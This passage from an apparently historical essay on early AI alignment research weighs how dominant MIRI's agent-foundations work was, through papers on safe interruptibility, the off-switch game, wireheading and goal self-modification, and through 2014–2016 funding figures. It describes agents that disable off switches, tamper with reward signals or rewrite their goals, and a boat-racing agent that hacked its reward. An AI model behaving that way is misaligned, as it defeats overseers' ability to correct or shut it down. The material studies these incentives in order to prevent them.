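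Orseau and Armstrong fixed this with a small change. When people interrupt the agent, the "Safe Sarsa" algorithm updates its estimate with an action the agent might have chosen itself, instead of the one people forced on it.

The proofs require that the button sometimes have no effect early in training, because an agent that people interrupt every time might never explore enough to learn its task. The chance that the button works then rises towards certainty. The results for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa also assume a finite environment in which the agent can get from any situation to any other.

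Orseau and Armstrong didn't know whether every learning algorithm could have this property. They also noted that a scheduled interruption, such as one at 2 a.m. every night, may need a completely different solution, because the agent should prepare for it. Their definition is about bias from past interruptions, so it doesn't guarantee that a capable planner won't try to stop a shutdown it predicts.

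Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* is about corrigibility, and MIRI called it "a new angle of attack on the problem of corrigibility" in *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016). The paper mostly uses reinforcement learning, although Orseau and Armstrong also proved a result about an ideal agent that no computer could run.

### Learning what biased people want

FHI's other main line of technical work was inferring people's preferences from their behavior. Most methods assumed that people choose the option they most prefer, apart from random mistakes. This assumption would lead to the wrong conclusion that someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit simply values smoking.

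In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman built systematic mistakes into the model. One is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value quickly at first and more slowly as the delay grows. A simple version divides each reward by 1 + d, where d is the delay in days. A person would then take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because 110/2 is only 55. But they would prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, because 110/32 is about 3.44 and 100/31 is about 3.23. On day 30, they change their mind and take the $100.

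In the paper's main example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, which passes a donut store. She doesn't foresee how tempting the donuts will be at close range, and she gives in. Beth has similar tastes but does foresee it, so she takes a longer route to the cafe. The model considers many possible people with different tastes, beliefs, kinds of planning and amounts of random error, and updates the probability of each after watching what someone does:

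P(person | actions) ∝ P(actions | person) × P(person)

Evans and colleagues tested the model on someone who chose the donut store twice and reached the cafe once, by the long route. The model gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the cafe, while a model without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for donuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought the person preferred the cafe.

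This is weak support for the model. The 54% has a margin of error of 7 points, so it is compatible with an even split. It is also the share of people who agreed, while the model's 59% is a level of confidence. Another of their experiments gives better evidence. In it, 120 people who knew that Alice and Beth had both favoured the cafe before rated explanations for their routes, and they rated temptation highest. But even perfect agreement would show only that the model's inferences about motives match people's, which could be wrong. Evans and colleagues listed finding a better standard as a priority.

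A deeper objection is that different mixtures of bias and value can produce the same behaviour. Beth might be avoiding donuts, or she might be heading for a noodle shop that she doesn't know is closed. The model keeps several explanations open, and further observations can rule some of them out. But some explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation. A person who always picks the best option by one standard behaves exactly like a person who always picks the worst by the opposite standard. An observer can tell them apart only by making assumptions about how people plan.

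*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) gave a partial answer by showing that, when choices are uncertain, an observer can identify how someone trades off two kinds of mistake even if the person decides imperfectly. But this applies to separate choices between two options, so it doesn't settle cases such as Alice's walk, where each step depends on a longer plan.

The work on preferences is about value learning, so it belongs to agent foundations in the wide sense. However, Evans was at Oxford, his two co-authors were at Stanford, and their approach came from cognitive science and machine learning.

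### FHI's priorities in 2016

The Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* lists four core areas: macrostrategy, technical AI safety, AI strategy and biotechnology safety. It says FHI had "a comparative advantage" in AI strategy and planned "an even stronger focus" on it in 2017. In this report, macrostrategy includes AI strategy. Besides the openness paper, FHI's strategy work in 2016 included a working paper by Bostrom and others on policy for machine superintelligence.

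Along with the interruptibility paper, the review's technical section lists Jan Leike's papers on the grain of truth problem, Thompson sampling and how to measure exploration. Evans led papers on human guidance during reinforcement learning and on agents that must pay to observe their rewards. Outside that section, the review mentions a paper on decision theory by Ben Levinstein and Nate Soares of MIRI.

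The table sorts sixteen FHI works on AI from 2010 to 2016 by method, as the previous section did with the agendas.

| Category | Works | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations, narrow sense | Grain of truth; decision theory | 2 |
| Agent foundations, wide sense only | Utility indifference; *Corrigibility* | 2 |
| Other technical work | Interruptibility; preference inference; Thompson sampling; exploration; human guidance; costly rewards | 6 |
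| Macrostrategy | Machine intelligence poll; arms race model; Bostrom's 2012 paper; *Superintelligence*; openness; superintelligence policy | 6 |

Agent foundations makes up 13% of these works in the narrow sense and 25% in the wide sense. Among the ten technical works, the shares are 20% and 40%. Counting the works on interruptibility and preference inference as agent foundations in the wide sense, because of their subjects, would raise the wide share of technical works from 40% to 60%.

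These figures are only a rough guide, because the list isn't a complete bibliography and a bestselling book counts as much as a workshop paper. Seven of the ten technical works date from 2016, so the table probably overstates how much of FHI's earlier work was technical. FHI also deserves only limited credit for the two papers counted as narrow work, because both had co-authors at MIRI and Leike wrote his before he joined FHI.

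### A second centre, a partner or a strategy institute?

FHI clearly worked with MIRI on corrigibility. Armstrong listed both institutes as his affiliations on the interruptibility paper. In May 2016, ten people from MIRI flew to Oxford for a week-long workshop on controlling AI, and the two then ran a 22-day series of talks and workshops in Berkeley.

One can also argue that FHI was a second technical centre by 2016. Evans's research didn't depend on MIRI, and FHI's researchers were meeting DeepMind's every week. The argument is much weaker for earlier years, when FHI had only a few technical researchers and shared the work on corrigibility with MIRI.

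"Strategy institute" is the label that fits FHI best over the whole period. Its most influential work on AI was *Superintelligence*, and it thought it had the most to offer on strategy. Including FHI therefore lowers agent foundations' share of the whole field more than it lowers agent foundations' share of technical work.

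## What did universities and AI companies work on?

By the end of 2016, researchers in universities and AI companies had produced a little alignment work, most of it that year. Little of it was agent foundations in the narrow sense. Researchers at Berkeley studied how a robot could learn what a person wants, while a group at the Australian National University (ANU) developed theory much like MIRI's. The companies mostly worked on machine learning. Other academics had spent decades trying to stop learning systems from causing damage, without any particular interest in advanced AI. Whether we count their work affects how dominant agent foundations looks more than everything else combined.

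### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley started from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches someone act and infers what reward they are pursuing. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) pointed out two flaws in using this method for alignment. The first is that the robot might adopt a person's goal as its own, so that after watching people in the morning it wants coffee for itself. That is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent goal of getting people what they want. The second is that the method assumes people do each task as efficiently as they can, as if nobody were watching. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee would do better to explain the steps and show it where the spare supplies are than to make a cup quickly.

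They therefore described the problem as a game between a human and a robot:

- A parameter θ describes what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot only has a probability for each possible value.
- In each round, both players see the state of the world, s, and choose actions, a_H and a_R. Each then sees what the other did.
- Both players receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ).

Because they share the reward, the human benefits from teaching and the robot benefits from learning, even though nobody programmed either goal separately.

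In the paper's example, the human makes two items, which can be paperclips, staples or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, so if θ is 0.49, the human likes staples slightly more. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But the robot would conclude that she strongly prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

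The same calculation shows that she should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55). Someone who ignored the robot would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. This proves that an expert's normal behaviour isn't always the best demonstration, so a robot that expects normal behaviour can misread a good teacher.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that finding the best pair of strategies is equivalent to a planning problem for a single decision-maker with incomplete information. The robot needs to track only the current state and its probabilities for θ, not the whole history of the game. This makes the problem much easier than the general case of two cooperating players with private information, but it is still hard to solve. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al.,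 2018) reduced the computation exponentially and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational.

The 2016 experiments used a simulated grid where some areas were worth more than others. The robot watched the human steer a path, then had to collect as much reward as it could by itself. An expert path went straight to the best area and stayed there, while a teaching path visited other good areas too. Across 500 random sets of preferences, robots did better after the teaching paths on every measure. However, the "human" was an algorithm that knew how the robot learned, so the result is weak evidence of how well real people would teach. In the theory, the human and robot can also agree on their strategies in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged was infeasible in practice.

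### The off-switch game

The same four researchers used this approach to study shutdown. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot is considering an action whose value to a human, U, is uncertain. The robot has three choices:

- It can act immediately and bypass the human, for example by disabling its off switch.
- It can announce the action and wait. The human then either allows it or switches the robot off.
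- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the action is worth 10 if it is good and −10 if it is bad, and the robot is 60% sure that it is good. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits, a human who knows what she wants will allow a good action and stop a bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The robot therefore prefers to leave its off switch working. It doesn't need an instruction to accept shutdown, because it can learn from the human's decision whether the action is good.

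The argument gets weaker as the robot becomes more confident, especially if the human makes mistakes. The table gives the average value of each choice.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act immediately | Wait for a human who never errs | Wait for a human who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

A robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting, and it has a reason to disable the switch if the human makes any mistakes. If the human is wrong 10% of the time, a robot that favours the action should wait only if it is less than 90% sure, because her judgement is then more reliable than its own.

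In general, the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here E means the average over the robot's beliefs, and π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that Δ is never negative if the human is rational, and that it is positive if the robot also thinks the action could be either good or bad. They then considered a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula becomes:

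Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(override)

The first term is the robot's uncertainty multiplied by how strongly the human's decision depends on the action's real value. The second is the value lost by letting the human overrule the robot's best guess. Deference isn't always desirable. The paper's example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car can work out what it should do and the toddler can't, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

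Soares and colleagues had tried to make an agent indifferent to shutdown. In the off-switch game, indifference is roughly the best one can get from a robot that treats the human as a random event. The Berkeley researchers avoided this limit by having the robot treat the human's choice as evidence about what the human wants.

Their solution depends heavily on the human being the robot's only source of evidence about U. If the robot could learn about U another way, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. Designers also can't make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be bad at choosing useful actions. The game covers only one decision, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left sequences of decisions to future work.

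Later researchers kept the central idea but relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models several kinds of limited human rationality and finds that, even then, a robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

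The two Berkeley papers are about value learning and corrigibility, which both belong to agent foundations in the wide sense. Hadfield-Menell also presented the off-switch game at the 2016 talk series that MIRI and FHI ran in Berkeley. But the papers' methods came from robotics, game theory and the economics of incentives, and neither depends on a theory of logical uncertainty or self-reference. If they count as agent foundations, the term covers more than MIRI's own programme.

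### Marcus Hutter's group in Australia

The ANU group is harder to classify. Hutter is best known for AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every environment a computer program could generate, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but researchers use it to study what an extremely capable agent would do, much as MIRI did with its own idealised agents. Jan Leike's work on the grain of truth problem came out of this group.

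At the Australian National University, Everitt, Filan and colleagues studied whether an agent that could rewrite its own goals would choose to. Omohundro had argued that it wouldn't, because a future version with different goals would be less likely to achieve the present ones. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) showed that the answer depends on how the agent evaluates the future.

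One of their examples is a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface. By typing a command instead of a move, it can replace its goal of winning with a goal that gives it a perfect score whatever happens. Suppose it expects to win 60% of the time if it keeps its goal, and never if it stops trying. There are three ways it could evaluate the change:

| How the agent evaluates the future | Keep the goal | Replace the goal |
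|---|---|---|
| By whatever goal it will have then | 0.6 | 1 |
| By its current goal, without expecting its behaviour to change | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| By its current goal, expecting its behaviour to change | 0.6 | 0 |

In the first case, the agent replaces its goal. In the second, it has no reason to avoid doing so and might do it by accident. It has a reason to keep its goal only in the third case. Everitt and colleagues concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless only for agents of the third kind. Bill Hibbard had proved in 2012 that such an agent has at least one best strategy that leaves its goals alone. Everitt and colleagues proved that essentially all of its best strategies do, which is more useful for safety because it rules out strategies that change the agent's goals.

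Another paper from the same month deals with wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its reward signal instead of its goals. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, proposed an agent that uses rewards as evidence about what its designers want. This alone doesn't help, since the agent could still fake the evidence. They therefore added a rule that it may take an action only if two of its predictions agree:

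B(r | s) = C(r | s)

B is the probability of observing reward r in state s. C is the probability that s really deserves r, according to the agent's beliefs about its designers' values. Suppose a chess program thinks there is a 50% chance that a position counts as a win. If it rigs its sensor, it will almost certainly observe a win. B and C no longer match, so the rule forbids the action. Everitt and Hutter compared rigging the sensor to holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes while looking in the fridge.

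"Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning" (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposed a rule to stop an agent from wireheading, or tampering with its own reward signal. The agent may take an action only if its prediction of the reward it will observe matches its prediction of the reward the true utility function would give. Everitt and Hutter proved that an agent following this rule has no incentive to wirehead. Designers don't have to list every form of tampering in advance, but they do have to give the agent starting beliefs that make the two predictions match when the reward signal is working properly, and Everitt and Hutter had no robust method for doing so. Their model also covers only a single action and reward.

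The first of these papers is close to agent foundations in the narrow sense, because it is about an idealised agent that reasons about its own successors. The second is about value learning, so it counts only in the wide sense. Both use a mathematical theory that Hutter had already developed independently of MIRI. But MIRI-sponsored workshops led to the self-modification paper and to the 2017 analysis of the off-switch game, which Everitt and Hutter co-wrote.

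We could reasonably describe the ANU group as academics doing their own research, as outside contributors to MIRI's programme, or as both. If we count by topic, the ANU papers increase agent foundations' share of technical work. If we count only MIRI's output as agent foundations, most of them count as other work instead. Counting by topic makes more sense here because the popular claim is about an approach, but the result then partly reflects interest within universities, not just MIRI's importance.

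### DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI

Hutter also influenced DeepMind through Shane Legg, his former doctoral student, who co-founded the London company in 2010. In a 2011 interview for LessWrong, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". Google bought DeepMind in 2014. As of December 2016, DeepMind's main publication on alignment was Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents*. Leike had joined DeepMind by then but kept an affiliation with FHI.

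Safety research at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, grew out of ordinary machine learning. Amodei and Olah worked there when they led the work on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Google researchers had also been studying adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a system fail. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too small for people to notice could make a classifier mislabel an image. In July 2016, Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio found that altered images often still fooled a classifier after being printed and photographed with a phone.

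OpenAI was concerned about advanced AI from its founding in December 2015. John Schulman, one of its founders, co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, and Amodei moved there from Google during 2016. That December, Amodei and Jack Clark described an OpenAI agent that had learned to play a boat-racing game. The game awarded points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire and crashed into other boats, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

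This was a working example of reward hacking that researchers could reproduce and try to fix, though they couldn't tell from a single game how common the problem was.

By the end of 2016, the three companies had published little work that was clearly about alignment, and none of it was agent foundations in the narrow sense. OpenAI and DeepMind published their joint paper on learning from human preferences in June 2017, so including it would make company research before 2017 look more developed than it was.

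### Safety research done for other reasons

The companies' output was small compared with the academic literature on safe reinforcement learning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) cites over 120 works, although some are general textbooks or papers on other subjects. Its main comparison table lists 30 methods or groups of closely related methods, dating from 1992 to 2013. García and Fernández submitted the survey in December 2013, so it leaves out nearly everything from the years when MIRI was concentrating on mathematics.

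Ten of the 30 entries change what the system tries to achieve. One way to do this is to judge a plan by its worst possible result instead of its average. In an example from the survey, one plan earns 311 points on average but could earn as little as 44, while another always earns 310. An ordinary learner would choose the first, and a worst-case learner would choose the second. But worst-case methods can be far too pessimistic and may reject a good plan because of a very unlikely accident.

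The other 20 entries change how the system explores, for example by starting with demonstrations from a teacher or asking for help in unfamiliar states. A standard test is hovering a helicopter, which an untrained system will soon crash if it tries random actions.

Researchers usually worked on safe reinforcement learning to protect equipment or improve performance. In their survey, García and Fernández give expensive robots as an example of where safety matters, and note that robots would last longer with less damage. Their separate paper, *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, tested a method on car parking, pole-balancing, helicopter hovering and business management. One entry in the survey's table is about debt collection. The survey's bibliography includes a paper by Hutter, but nothing by MIRI, Bostrom or Omohundro. A much later overview, *A Review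 of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues), still gives driverless cars and robotics as its main examples.

There were other such fields besides safe reinforcement learning. Researchers studied adversarial examples out of interest in security or in how neural networks generalise. Engineers used formal verification to check software and hardware. Others studied how trained systems reach their outputs, known as interpretability, because it helped them find mistakes or improve their models. Much of this work would have gone ahead even if nobody had worried about advanced AI.

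### Should this work count?

The best argument for counting this work as alignment research is that alignment researchers put the same problems on their agendas. Amodei and colleagues included safe exploration among their five problems, and Soares and Fallenstein considered program verification crucial, though they left it to others. It seems odd to count a problem as alignment when someone at Google describes it but ignore the people who had already been trying to solve it for twenty years, since their motives don't affect how well their methods work.

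Some of the methods resemble ideas that alignment researchers later discussed. In a few that García and Fernández surveyed, a person watches the system learn and decides when a situation is dangerous. They warn that the human teacher may step in on one occasion and do nothing on a very similar one. The same problem arises in the off-switch game when the human makes mistakes.

Dividing researchers by motive also works poorly. Pieter Abbeel co-wrote both Berkeley papers, and three of the 30 entries in the survey's table are based on his earlier work on safe exploration and on teaching helicopters to fly from demonstrations. A rule based on motive would have to count some of his papers and leave out others, even though the later papers draw on the same field as the earlier ones.

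MIRI was one of the few places at the time that employed people worried about advanced AI to do technical work. If we count only people who had that worry, agent foundations will look dominant partly because of how we chose the comparison.

The argument against counting this work is that most of it addresses a different problem. Most of the methods in the survey assume that the designers have already specified the right goal or can recognise a dangerous state. Keeping a helicopter from crashing while it learns makes it safer, but doesn't correct a wrong goal. The methods also wouldn't stop a more capable system from tampering with its reward or its off switch, which Everitt, Hutter and the Berkeley researchers were trying to prevent.

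It is also hard to decide which work to leave out. If any work on avoiding damage counted as alignment research, we would have to include much of control engineering and software testing. Agent foundations would then be a tiny share of the total in every year, but only because engineering is so large. When people say that the early field was mostly agent foundations, they usually mean the community that set out to make advanced AI safe, and a paper on debt collection isn't evidence about that community.

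The choice makes a large difference, as a rough calculation shows. Ten of the survey's 30 entries date from 2010 to 2013. If work continued at that rate, the next four years would add about ten more. Seven central papers represented agent foundations in an earlier section. Its share would then be at most 7 out of 17, or 41%, even if nobody had done any other alignment research. Neither list is complete, and the survey covers only one of the neighbouring fields. If adversarial examples, verification and interpretability are also counted, it seems agent foundations could not have made up a majority of technical output.

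The effect is even larger for the years before 2013. The survey's table has 28 entries from 2012 or earlier, while only a handful of papers and posts from those years could count as agent foundations. If the 28 entries are counted, agent foundations did not make up a majority of technical output, which was the only kind of dominance that seemed possible then.

A compromise is to ignore motives and count only work on learning what people want or keeping them in control. The closest matches are probably the four of the 30 entries in which a human decides what is risky. All four date from 2008 or earlier, so this test would somewhat lower agent foundations' share of the early output but barely change its share from 2013 to 2016.

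This test fits the definition of alignment better than counting everything with "safe" in its title. By this test, agent foundations may have made up most technical alignment work for a short time around 2014, before the Berkeley and company papers appeared. But many other people were working on the safety of AI systems, and most of them had probably never heard of MIRI.

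## Where did the money go?

MIRI spent most of the money that went to technical alignment research in 2014 and 2015, but less than half of it in 2016. Its own spending nearly doubled over those years. Its share fell because companies and universities, which had spent almost nothing in 2014, together outspent it in 2016.

Most of the evidence comes from one analysis, Seb Farquhar's estimates of the field's annual spending, which the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) published in February 2017. FLI funded the analysis, and people across the field, including Andrew Critch of MIRI, helped with data or comments. The estimates start in 2014, so they miss MIRI's first year of concentrating on mathematics.

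### How Farquhar made his estimates

Farquhar counted a project only if its staff considered it AI safety work or if others in the field pointed it out to him. He defined AI safety as reducing the risk that superintelligent machines pose to humanity's survival. He left out computer scientists who worked on verification or transparency for other reasons, and everyone working on near-term AI policy. His totals therefore cover the community that set out to make advanced AI safe, but not the wider academic research described in the previous section.

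For companies, he asked some of their researchers and some people outside how much time went to safety. He then multiplied that time by about $300,000 a year per full-time researcher, including overheads and computing. His estimate of $0.45m for OpenAI in 2016, for example, represents one and a half full-time researchers.

He tried to count grant money in the year the recipients did the work, not the year the funder announced the grant. FLI awarded its grants in 2015, but he assumed that recipients spent nothing that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. A $200,000 FLI grant therefore adds $74,000 to the total for 2016.

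The table gives his estimates in millions of dollars. MIRI was the only nonprofit he found doing technical work, so its budget is used here as a proxy for spending on agent foundations in the wide sense.

| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 |
| Companies | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 |
| Universities | 0 | 0 | 1.22 |
| **All technical work** | 0.95 | 2.35 | 4.66 |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 |
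| Ethics, outreach and rationality training | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| **Whole field** | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 |
| MIRI's technical share | 0.95 ÷ 0.95 = 100% | 1.65 ÷ 2.35 = 70% | 1.84 ÷ 4.66 = 39% |
| MIRI's whole-field share | 0.95 ÷ 1.75 = 54% | 1.65 ÷ 3.28 = 50% | 1.84 ÷ 6.56 = 28% |

Technical spending grew by $3.71m between 2014 and 2016. MIRI accounted for $0.89m (24%) of that growth, companies for 43%, and universities for 33%.

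MIRI was still the largest technical group by spending in 2016, followed by DeepMind at about $1m. Farquhar described MIRI's agenda as "the largest coherent research project" in the field. Agent foundations no longer accounted for most spending on technical work, but it was still the largest single programme.

### How reliable are the figures?

The figures for MIRI are the most reliable because they come from MIRI's own published budgets (MIRI 2016): $950,000 in 2014, $1.65m in 2015 and about $1.75m in 2016. Farquhar added $90,000 from an FLI grant to the 2016 figure. He probably counted that money twice, since MIRI (2015) had already included about $100,000 from FLI in its planned budget for the year. Removing the duplicate lowers MIRI's technical share from 39% to 38%.

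The rest of the data is rougher. Farquhar wrote that more than 50 organisations had AI safety programmes in 2016, but he listed only 45 programmes, several of them at the same organisations. He also wrote that strategy budgets grew by about 20% that year, but his own totals show 61%. Neither slip affects MIRI's technical share, but both are reasons not to rely on the second digit of any percentage.

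It is more useful to change his assumptions and see whether MIRI's share crosses 50%.

Farquhar counted FHI's own budget and its joint research centre with Cambridge entirely as strategy, although FHI had a small technical group. FHI was paying nine researchers in April 2014 (Beckstead, 2014, *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014*), so a quarter of its budget is a reasonable guess for technical work. That would move $0.20m out of strategy, and MIRI's share of technical spending in 2014 would be $0.95m ÷ $1.15m, or 83%. Even if all of FHI's work had been technical, MIRI's share would have been 54%.

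The assumed cost of company researchers matters more. Farquhar warned that a researcher who moved from a nonprofit to a company could look far more expensive without producing more. If each company researcher cost $150,000, companies would have spent $0.80m in 2016 and MIRI's share would rise to 48%, while at $600,000 each MIRI's share would fall to 29%. Farquhar may also have overestimated DeepMind's spending, because most of its new safety researchers arrived at the very end of 2016. If DeepMind spent only as much as in 2015, MIRI's share was 45%.

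His timetable for FLI's grants looks slightly late. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) described the projects as having run for a year and a half, which means they started around October 2015. If universities spent a tenth of their technical grants by the end of that year, MIRI's share in 2015 drops from 70% to 62%.

Not all of MIRI's budget paid for research, either. In 2016 MIRI hired a fundraiser, an office manager and a writer, and it also ran workshops and gave talks. MIRI didn't publish a breakdown showing how much went to research, but FHI's costs offer a rough guide. Beckstead reported that a year of a researcher's time cost FHI about £55,000 for salary and basic expenses, and £77,000 with travel, events and support staff, so the extras made up 29% of the larger figure. Taking 30% off MIRI's budget lowers its technical share in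 2016 to 31%. This adjustment is harsh on MIRI, because the figures for companies and universities still include overheads.

To find the share that went to agent foundations rather than to MIRI as a whole, we also have to subtract MIRI's machine learning agenda. We estimated earlier that MIRI probably spent more than two thirds of its 2016 research time on its original agenda, agent foundations. Two thirds of $1.84m is $1.23m, which is 26% of technical spending and 19% of the whole field's spending. The true shares were probably somewhat higher. Even $1.23m is more than DeepMind spent on safety, so agent foundations was still the largest single technical programme of 2016.

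The share rises if we count agent foundations in the wide sense, which includes the value learning work at several universities. Adding $0.52m of FLI grants for value learning and CHAI's first $0.05m to MIRI's full budget gives $2.41m, or 52% of technical spending in 2016. But this figure is generous, because it includes MIRI's machine learning work and treats every value learning project as agent foundations, whatever its methods.

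| Assumption | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar's own | 100% | 70% | 39% |
| A quarter of FHI's budget was technical | 83% | 64% | 37% |
| Company researchers cost $150,000 | 100% | 83% | 48% |
| Company researchers cost $600,000 | 100% | 54% | 29% |
| Universities spent a tenth of FLI's technical grants in 2015 | 100% | 62% | 42% |
| 30% of MIRI's budget wasn't for research | 100% | 62% | 31% |
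| A third of MIRI's 2016 budget was for machine learning | 100% | 70% | 26% |
| Value learning elsewhere counts as agent foundations | 100% | 70% | 52% |

MIRI keeps its majority in 2014 and 2015 under any one of these assumptions, though several combined could remove it in 2015. In 2016 it has a majority only under the widest definition.

These figures don't give a share for the narrow sense, because MIRI didn't divide its budget by topic. The best clue is MIRI's review of 2016, in which it rated its progress as sizable on logical uncertainty and modest on decision theory, but limited on error tolerance and "weak-to-modest" on value specification. Progress isn't the same as effort, and MIRI had planned to put more effort into the last two. Still, the ratings fit the view that most of the money for the original agenda went to the narrow topics.

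The 100% figure for 2014 is the most doubtful, because it leaves out everyone who worked on neighbouring problems without calling it AI safety. Another $0.95m of technical work would bring MIRI's share down to half. Open Philanthropy later noted that many of FLI's projects had budgets of around $60,000 a year. Sixteen university projects of that size on safe exploration, verification or similar subjects would have been enough, and there were almost certainly more than that worldwide.

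### How much of FHI counts?

MIRI's share of the field's money in 2014 depends on how much of FHI's budget counts as AI safety, since FHI was the only other large organisation in Farquhar's figures for that year. Beckstead reported that FHI's total budget was about £700,000 a year, or roughly $1.17m at the exchange rate he used. Farquhar counted $0.80m of this, about two thirds, as AI safety.

How much of FHI's budget to count is a judgement, because the institute also studied subjects such as systemic risk in insurance and population ethics. If we count all of it, MIRI's share of the whole field's spending in 2014 falls from 54% to 45%, and if we count only half, the share rises to 62%. The claim that MIRI spent most of the whole field's money that year is therefore much weaker than the claim about technical work.

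By 2016, MIRI's whole-field share hardly depends on how much of FHI's spending is counted. Farquhar's figure for FHI, including the joint centre with Cambridge, is $1.20m. FHI spent about £1.1m on all its work that year, or $1.38m at December's exchange rate. Open Philanthropy (2017) similarly gave its yearly expenses as about £1m. Using the full $1.38m would lower MIRI's share from 28% to 27%. Farquhar may have counted too much, since his figure is 87% of FHI's spending in a year when it also worked on biotechnology and effective altruism. Counting two thirds, as he did for 2014, would raise MIRI's share to 29%.

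### FLI's grants

Spending shows what people were working on in a given year, while commitments show where funders expected the field to go. FLI made the first large commitment.

In January 2015 Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) $10m, and FLI set aside about $6m of it for a first round of grants. Nearly 300 teams applied, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). Open Philanthropy followed the selection closely, decided there were more good proposals than Musk's money would cover, and added $1,186,000. FLI awarded a total of $7.1m to 37 teams, according to its *2016 Annual Report*.

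Farquhar's data cover 34 of these grants. He seems to have left the others out because they dealt with near-term policy, such as autonomous weapons. The table sorts the 34 by subject, mostly using his labels, and gives his estimate of what each group spent in 2016.

| Subject | Grants | Spending in 2016 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's technical work | 1 | $0.09m | 4% |
| Value learning and machine ethics | 8 | $0.52m | 23% |
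| Other technical work, such as verification, robustness and transparency | 12 | $0.64m | 28% |
| The joint Oxford-Cambridge strategy centre | 1 | $0.50m | 22% |
| Other strategy | 7 | $0.28m | 12% |
| Ethics, outreach and rationality training | 5 | $0.26m | 11% |

The total of $2.29m is close to the roughly $2.2m that the Future of Life Institute put into AI research projects in 2016, which was 84% of the $2.6m it spent that year. Most of the payments were first instalments.

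MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists $250,252 from FLI, about 3.5% of the $7.1m. (MIRI also housed AI Impacts, a forecasting project with its own small FLI grant, which the table counts under strategy.) Bas Steunebrink's and Ramana Kumar's teams worked on a problem close to the narrow topics, how machines could stay safe while changing their own code. With their projects included, agent foundations in the narrow sense received about 7% of the money. In the wide sense, counting every value learning and machine ethics project, it received at most 27%.

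These shares reflect more than the reviewers' opinion of MIRI's approach. FLI designed the round to bring mainstream academics into the field, and most of them had never worked on agent foundations. It also advised finalists that requests for less than $100,000 had a better chance. Open Philanthropy thought this pressure to keep budgets small may have been one reason some strong teams withdrew and the winning projects included relatively little deep learning. The round therefore moved money away from MIRI's approach, but not much of it went to the methods that later dominated the field.

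Some of the new money may also have gone to existing research relabelled as AI safety, which could explain part of the fall in MIRI's share. After watching the projects for a year and a half, Open Philanthropy had become more worried about proposals that addressed AI safety in name while the researchers carried on with what they would have done anyway. Such a grant would have added existing research to Farquhar's count without creating alignment research. If half of the university work in 2016 was relabelled in this way, and we exclude it as we would have in 2014, MIRI's technical share was 45% instead of 39%. If all of it was, the share was 53%.

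### Open Philanthropy's grants in 2016

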